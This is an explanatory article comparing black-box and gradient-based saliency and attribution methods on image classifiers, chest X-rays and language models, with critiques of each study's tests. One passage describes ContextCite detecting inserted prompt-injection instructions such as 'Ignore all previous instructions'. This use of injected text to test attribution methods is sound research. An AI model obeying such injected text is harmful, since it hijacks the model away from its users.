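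A hit in the pointing game requires only one pixel in a large box. Nishankar and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a stricter test, which measures how much of a map's total score lies inside the exact outline of the object. A random map scores 0.18 on this test, and no method scored above 0.60. On three networks, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game but only 0.51 to 0.60 on the stricter test. The researchers left out the black-box methods because of how much computation they require.

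Including RISE would not have been very informative without a correction. Its maps were almost even, with a Gini coefficient of at most 0.036, where 0 means every pixel has the same score and values close to 1 mean a few pixels have nearly all of the total. A region's share of a map's total score can exceed its share of the area by at most the Gini coefficient. If the outline test used the same maps, RISE could therefore score at most about 0.22, however well it ranked the pixels. This limit would probably be due to the same large offset that lowers its score on the grids.

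### Radiologists as the standard

In medicine, experts can mark where a disease appears. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists and established the first human benchmark for the task. One of the seven was Occlusion, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Solving the 'black box'*. The other six were white-box methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The tests covered ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, and three types of convolutional network.

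Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* gives the overall result in its title. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on small or complex-shaped abnormalities, and that it located abnormalities better when the model was more confident.

Saliency maps still trailed radiologists four years later. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) checked whether the highest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area. It did for 58% of 520 findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38% with a vision transformer, while radiologists asked to mark the most representative point landed inside the area for 89%. At one hospital, the DenseNet's maps hit 96% of enlarged hearts but 49% of all findings. An enlarged heart is a large target in the middle of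 the image, so even a crude map will often hit it.

The study also ran LIME and SHAP on the transformer. Their results correlated moderately with each other (0.51 to 0.62) but weakly with Grad-CAM's (0.08 to 0.22). The researchers chose LIME and SHAP as the reference explanations for that network. This is reasonable given Grad-CAM's low hit rate, but the agreement between LIME and SHAP doesn't show that they are right, since two such similar methods may share the same errors.

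Black-box methods had no clear advantage in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025). On 921 chest X-rays, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM often missed the areas that radiologists had marked, and the three methods agreed little with each other.

All these comparisons assume that the classifier uses the same signs as the radiologist. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tests this by covering each cell of a 16-by-16 grid with the image's mean value and recording the change in the class score. The resulting Occlusion map correlated only weakly with Grad-CAM, at 0.17 for a ResNet-50 and 0.21 for a DenseNet-121. PACE, another mapping method applied to the same classifiers, agreed with radiologists better than Grad-CAM did when the test required only loose overlap, but it agreed less with the Occlusion map on every network.

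So a map can match the radiologist's judgment better while reflecting the classifier's reasoning less accurately. However, the study treats its Occlusion map as the classifier's true reasoning, and Occlusion can miss duplicate evidence, such as signs of disease in both lungs. The weak correlation therefore shows that the two maps differ, but not which one better reflects the classifier's reasoning.

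### Do the maps help people?

Saliency maps could also be judged by whether they help people predict what a model will do. Evidence on this is discouraging for saliency maps in general and doesn't clearly show that one family is better. Casper and colleagues review several user studies, including one by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal on predicting a model's behaviour and one by Giang Nguyen and colleagues on the usefulness of attribution maps, and conclude that attribution methods often struggle to beat trivial baselines. In one task from the Nguyen study, maps were less useful than looking at example data.

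These studies measure something different from the trigger and grid tests, since a correct map can be too hard to read and a misleading one can increase a user's confidence. Hesse and colleagues point out that people can't directly judge whether an explanation of a complex network is correct, so a user's approval is weak evidence that a map is right.

### Differences that recur across the tests

Neither family is consistently better at finding the right evidence. Black-box methods did best on the planted patches, while Integrated Gradients did best at telling bird species apart. The trigger, grid and bird tests used mostly convolutional networks, and the rankings from these tests may not apply to transformers, given the low correlation that Nishankar and colleagues found.

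The results for individual methods are more consistent. Occlusion does well when the evidence is one compact region, whether a trigger or a whole photograph in a grid. LIME finds the right region about as often as the best gradient methods in the bird and pointing tests, but its maps change a lot when the picture changes slightly. RISE is stable but imprecise, and some of its low scores come from measures that count its offset as attribution. Gradient times input was among the weakest methods in the bird and pointing tests, and it was useful on the grids only after blurring.

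The choice of method within a family matters more than the choice of family. In the pointing game, average scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 for black-box methods and from 0.71 to 0.88 for methods that use gradients, so the best of each were almost equal. Someone who can only query a model may lose little accuracy in locating the evidence, but will need more computing time. LIME took 1.5 seconds per map, compared with 0.02 seconds for SmoothGrad.

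## How well do black-box methods work on language models?

Explaining a closed language model, which outsiders can only query, is harder than explaining an image classifier. The classifier returns a score for each category, so a black-box method can compare the same score before and after each change to the image. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It often gives different answers to the same prompt, and the interface may not return the token probabilities that would reveal small shifts.

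The features can be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. Because every output token is a separate prediction, a complete explanation has one score for each pair of input feature and output token. With tokens as features, a 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer produce 100,000 scores. Poché and colleagues' software library lets users pick one output token and see its scores. The methods below mostly reduce the answer, or one sentence of it, to a single number.

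### From an answer to a score

One option is to keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model is to write it after each change to the prompt. If the answer $y$ consists of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ and the prompt is $x$, then

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_j \log P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x).$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.36. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the last probability to 0.05, the product falls to 0.036. The sentence's score is the drop in the product's natural logarithm, about 2.3. The model generates no new text, so there is no sampling noise. But the interface has to score text the user supplies. Probabilities for the tokens the model has just generated aren't enough, because it may generate a different answer once the sentence is removed.

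Scoring the probability of a fixed answer also penalises paraphrases, as Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. Removing "reply in one sentence" from a prompt may leave the facts in the answer unchanged but make the original wording very unlikely.

The user can instead let the model write a new answer and measure how similar it is to the old one. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, based on a language model's internal representations. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) compares log probability, BERTScore and another similarity measure, BARTScore, as ways to turn text into a number for its method, MExGen. A similarity score doesn't require token probabilities, but it depends on the model used to measure similarity.

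After a change to the prompt, a model's new answer may differ from the old one by chance. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) prompts each model 500 times when answers vary and explains the most frequent answer. That works for short answers, but long ones may never repeat. The alternative is to sample many answers before and after the change and compare the two sets.

### Removing sentences at random

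*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of a fixed answer to find which sentences in a supplied text led to it. The method runs the model on random subsets of the sentences, records the answer's probability $p$ for each subset, and fits a linear surrogate to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, much as LIME does. Since usually only a few sentences matter, a penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero, which keeps the number of queries low. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

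The ContextCite paper also reports a test with a known answer, similar to the planted triggers in images. The supplied text contained inserted instructions meant to hijack the model, such as "Ignore all previous instructions". When the attack worked, ContextCite ranked the inserted text first more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite holds the earlier sentences of an answer fixed when it explains a later one, which can hide the source of a repeated fact. If an answer gives Friday as the deadline and then advises sending the form by Friday, the advice stays likely even after the document containing the date is removed.

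*TokenSHAP* (2024) estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt from random samples and reports better agreement with human judgments than existing methods. gSMILE, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends LIME to language models by generating a new answer for each altered prompt. Newer methods are designed to work without token probabilities or without querying the closed model again for every change to the prompt.

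### Swapping words and comparing sets of answers

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace words with near-synonyms instead of deleting them. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), needs only the text of the answers:

1. Ask GPT-4 for a few near-synonyms of each word in the prompt.
2. Swap in one synonym at a time and sample answers to the original and the altered prompt. The published code draws 40 answers by default.
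3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. Measure the energy distance between the two sets of embeddings.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets, 500 times by default, to see how often chance alone produces a distance at least as large.
6. Average the distances and the resulting p-values over the synonyms and over all places where the word occurs.

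With $n$ answers $y_a$ to the original prompt, $m$ answers $y'_b$ to the altered one, and a distance $d$ between embeddings, the energy distance is

$$E = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y'_b) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y_b) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y'_a, y'_b).$$

It is large when answers from different sets are further apart than answers from the same set. Rauba and colleagues chose it partly because it should capture more than a shift in the average. In their final experiments, however, $d$ is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If $\bar u$ and $\bar u'$ are the averages of the two sets after scaling every embedding to length 1, the formula then simplifies to

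$$E = \lVert \bar u - \bar u' \rVert^2.$$

It compares only the averages, so two different sets of answers with the same average would score zero. This may not matter much in practice, because two other distances gave similar results in their tests.

Words with no effect also get a positive score. If two answers to the same prompt are on average $\mu$ apart and each set has $n$ answers, the expected score of an irrelevant word is $2\mu/n$, or 5% of $\mu$ with 40 answers per set. This offset grows as the answers vary more, which makes every word appear more important. The shuffling in step 5 accounts for the offset, but the heatmaps show the uncorrected scores.

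The swaps are meant to imitate a gradient, and like a gradient, they can miss words that the answer depends on. In a prompt that mentions a patient's penicillin allergy, replacing "allergic" with "hypersensitive" should hardly change the advice, so the word scores low even if the advice depends on the allergy. Other swaps change the meaning too much. For a prompt about insider trading, the suggested replacements for "insider" include "in-house", but "in-house trading" doesn't describe a crime. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in the answers divided by the size of the swap, but their algorithm leaves out the division.

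Rauba and colleagues demonstrate DBSA on examples and vary its settings, but don't benchmark it against another method because they consider the task new. In a medical example, DBSA highlighted the five highest-scoring words of a patient description, although none of the five had a statistically significant effect. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model is stable. But the test may have missed real effects, particularly because it averages p-values. If three synonyms give p-values of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.2, for instance, the average is 0.13 and the word doesn't count as significant.

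### Scoring a closed model's answer with an open one

Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, query the closed model only once. A smaller open model then stands in for it:

1. Get an answer from the closed model, in their tests GPT-4o-mini.
2. Mask parts of the prompt and let the open model, Qwen-8B, calculate how likely the original answer is.
3. Give more weight to altered prompts that are close to the original. The name comes from this step, which measures closeness using rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a common way for language models to encode word order.
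4. Fit a linear surrogate to the changes in the open model's probabilities, and use the absolute sizes of its coefficients as scores.

Because of the absolute values, a sentence that argues against the answer can look the same as one that supports it.

The first test used 50 exam questions from the MMLU collection. People marked the five most influential words in each question. RoPE-LIME and gSMILE each used 60 altered prompts. The overlap row shows the number of words chosen by both people and the method, divided by the number chosen by either.

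| Measure | gSMILE with GPT-4o-mini | RoPE-LIME with Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the marked words | 0.248 | 0.364 |
| AUROC (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.431 | 0.563 |

RoPE-LIME scored only slightly above chance, and gSMILE scored below it. Picov and Goru conclude that attribution on short prompts doesn't strictly require a closed model. But the methods also score answers differently. gSMILE compares newly generated text, while RoPE-LIME uses probabilities, which are much less noisy, so RoPE-LIME's better result may have little to do with the change of model.

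The second test used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and compared RoPE-LIME with removing one sentence at a time. In the group of questions with six to eight sentences, RoPE-LIME had an AUROC of 0.641, compared with 0.447 for single removals, and it also scored higher in the other four groups. However, Picov and Goru report the best of 18 sampling settings for each group. In the group with the most sentences, which had only 24 questions, the best setting scored 0.815 and the next best 0.683.

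Both tests compare the scores with what people consider important, so neither can establish that the scores explain GPT-4o-mini's answers. The maps show which parts of the prompt make the answer likely for Qwen-8B. GPT-4o-mini may have written the same answer for other reasons, for example by using a fact from its training data that Qwen-8B could get only from the prompt. Removing the top-ranked sentences and querying GPT-4o-mini again would test this directly, with only a few extra calls per question.

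A stand-in model's attributions may not match those of the target model. *AttriBoT* (2024), which speeds up the removal of one source at a time, found that smaller stand-in models gave attributions less faithful to the target model's. Rauba and colleagues compared DBSA's word rankings across seven models. GPT-4's ranking had correlations between −0.07 and 0.14 with the other six, and the highest correlation between any two models was 0.44. Sampling noise may explain part of this, since the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated when they used few answers.

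If the stand-in is open, gradients are available too. RoPE-LIME therefore uses a black-box method on a model that doesn't require one.

### Learning from 20,000 answers

Rezaee and colleagues train their stand-in on the target model's own answers. Their method, ESCI, scores the sentences of a prompt:

1. Collect 20,000 prompts with the target model's answers.
2. Train a network to assign each prompt and answer a number called energy, which should be low for real pairs. The contrasting examples include answers by people or another language model, and fragments of prompts and answers that don't belong together.
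3. Train a second network, the interpreter, to select the prompt sentences that led to a chosen sentence of the answer.
4. From then on, run only the interpreter, which needs no further queries to the target model.

If $x_S$ contains the selected prompt sentences, $x_{\setminus S}$ the remaining ones and $y_T$ the chosen sentence of the answer, the interpreter minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(x_S, y_T) - \mathcal{E}(x_{\setminus S}, y_T) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

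The selected sentences should fit the chosen sentence well and the rest should fit it badly. The last term penalises large selection weights $m$, which keeps the selection short.

ESCI mainly learns which sentences tend to go together. During training it occasionally queries the target model with a shortened prompt, but Rezaee and colleagues consider this step optional for ordinary benchmarks. Without it, ESCI has no data on how removing a sentence changes the model's output. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational attribution rather than a causal model.

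In the faithfulness test, open models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Sufficiency measures how well a model still conveyed a chosen sentence when it saw only the selected facts. Comprehensiveness measures the same thing when the model saw only the other facts, and lower is better. A separate network judged whether the new text implied the sentence. The table shows sufficiency minus comprehensiveness, so higher is better.

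| How the facts were selected | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, using only the text of the answers | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Matching words between facts and answer | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Asking the model about its own answer | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME did slightly better than ESCI on both models, and much better by two other measures of whether the sentence was preserved. On embedding similarity, for example, LIME scored 0.301 on Llama and ESCI scored 0.023. On Gemma, the model's explanation of its own answer scored highest, although Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI beats these self-explanations.

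Beating the random selection is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the score depends on how many facts a method selects. Selecting half of them at random would score zero on average, since the two halves are interchangeable. Selecting only one or two at random will score much lower, because the facts left out are much more likely to be sufficient than the few selected.

For GPT-4o-mini, the closed model in the study, Rezaee and colleagues compared ESCI's choices with those of other language models. In one example about a car, ESCI gave 0.88 of the importance to the two-word title "fuel octane." Two language models gave 0 to the title and 0.70 to the question about the reader's Nissan. Their agreement doesn't prove them right, but the study could have tested whether the title mattered by running the prompt through GPT-4o-mini again without it.

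### The cost in calls

Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens in 25 sentences, and the user samples 20 answers for the original and 20 for each altered version. Removing each token in turn requires 500 × 20 + 20 = 10,020 answers, while removing each sentence in turn requires 25 × 20 + 20 = 520. Some interfaces return several answers per request, which reduces the number of requests but not the amount of text the model generates.

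| Method | Runs of the closed model |
|---|---|
| Removing each of 500 tokens, 20 answers each | 10,020 |
| Removing each of 25 sentences, 20 answers each | 520 |
| DBSA on 500 words, three synonyms per word, 40 answers each | 60,040 |
| LIME on sentences, as Rezaee and colleagues run it | 1,000 |
| gSMILE in the MMLU test | 60 |
| RoPE-LIME | 1 |
| ESCI | 20,000 once for training |

ESCI needs fewer total calls than this version of LIME after 20 prompts. It would take 625 prompts to need fewer than a method that uses 32 queries per prompt, as ContextCite did in its example. ESCI also has to be trained for each target model, and the versions that Rezaee and colleagues tested work only for the kind of task they were trained on.

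A user can save calls by scoring the sentences first and then only the words of the top sentence. With 20 tokens per sentence, the second step adds 400 calls, for a total of 920. But this shortcut misses a decisive word if its sentence scored low.

### Biases that return in text

Deleting a word often leaves a sentence that no one would write. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it correctly predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model has trained on such changes. It concludes that gradient methods fail the first condition and that perturbation methods fail the second, because the baseline is unlike the training data. The conclusion about perturbation methods is too sweeping, because shortened texts differ greatly in how strange they are, and a list of facts with one fact missing is still an ordinary list.

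Removing whole sentences avoids broken grammar, but it may leave a pronoun without the name it refers to, and removing the question from a prompt may only produce a request for clarification. MCal, which corrects a model's outputs, can't fix these problems because it doesn't work on written answers.

Sentences can also be too coarse a unit. If a medical note reads "the patient is not allergic to penicillin", a high score for the sentence doesn't show that the answer depended on "not". Scores for single words can also miss the meaning of a phrase. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives the example of a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Several methods marked "positive" or words near it but missed the phrase as a whole.

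Methods that change one feature at a time, such as DBSA, again fail when evidence is duplicated. If two retrieved documents give the same date, both score zero. A model may also have learned a fact in training, so removing the sentence that states it has little effect. The low score is correct if the model didn't need the sentence.

Sampling noise is harder to recognise in text than in an image, because any word could plausibly matter. Suppose a model given a 500-token input recommends signing a contract in half of its answers, and removing any single token doesn't change that rate. If 20 answers are sampled with each token removed, then on average about 1.3 of the tokens will seem to shift the rate by 35 percentage points or more, because the model happens to recommend signing in at most 3 or at least 17 of the 20 answers. If the input is instead divided into 25 sentences and each is removed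 in turn, a false alarm of this size occurs in only about one saliency map in 16.

### Comparisons with gradients on open models

On open models, researchers can run black-box and gradient-based methods on the same prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or outperformed scoring each sentence by the size of its gradient, by attention weights, or by removing one sentence at a time. As with images, the comparison somewhat favours the removal-based method, because the tests also remove sentences.

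Rezaee and colleagues report comprehensiveness for gradient-based and black-box methods on Gemma-2-9B, scoring how well the model still conveys a chosen sentence after the facts selected by each method are removed. The gradient-based methods scored 0.656 for GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and 0.636 for gradient times input. The black-box methods scored lower, with 0.589 for LIME without token probabilities and 0.572 for ESCI, so the facts they selected seem to matter more. But the methods didn't all select the same number of facts, and removing more facts lowers the score regardless of which facts they are.

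LIME itself lost little without token probabilities. On Llama, its sufficiency minus comprehensiveness was 0.149 with them and 0.131 without.

Huang and Chan correct an earlier test for the amount of text that each method keeps. The test removes tokens at random with probabilities based on their scores, so a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and the plain gradient kept 21. The random scores did better on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.087. Huang and Chan rescale every map so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens, and repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%.

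The paper compares several gradient methods with ReAGent, a black-box method that uses another language model to suggest replacement words. The table averages the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B over five data sets. In this version of the test, higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Needs gradients | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Yes | 0.49 | 0.69 |
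| Plain gradient | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Grad-ELLM, their own method | Yes | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| ReAGent | No | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Random scores | No | 0.40 | 0.64 |

ReAGent did worse than the gradient methods, and on comprehensiveness it was no better than random scores. Huang and Chan ran it with fewer steps to save time, so the full version might do better. The gradient methods weren't impressive either, since most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the maps rank the most important words badly.

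Black-box methods did best in comparisons that used whole sentences or facts and worst in the one that used single tokens. A plausible reason is that a few dozen queries can cover 25 sentences much better than 500 tokens. For open models, Poché and colleagues estimate that black-box methods typically need 10 to 100 forward passes and gradient methods 5 to 20 gradient computations, so either takes seconds.

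All the models explained in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the open ones are small. Newer models often write long reasoning before they answer. If a method holds this reasoning fixed, the prompt may seem to hardly matter, because the reasoning already contains the answer. If the model instead writes new reasoning after every change to the prompt, its answers may vary more and the user will need more samples.
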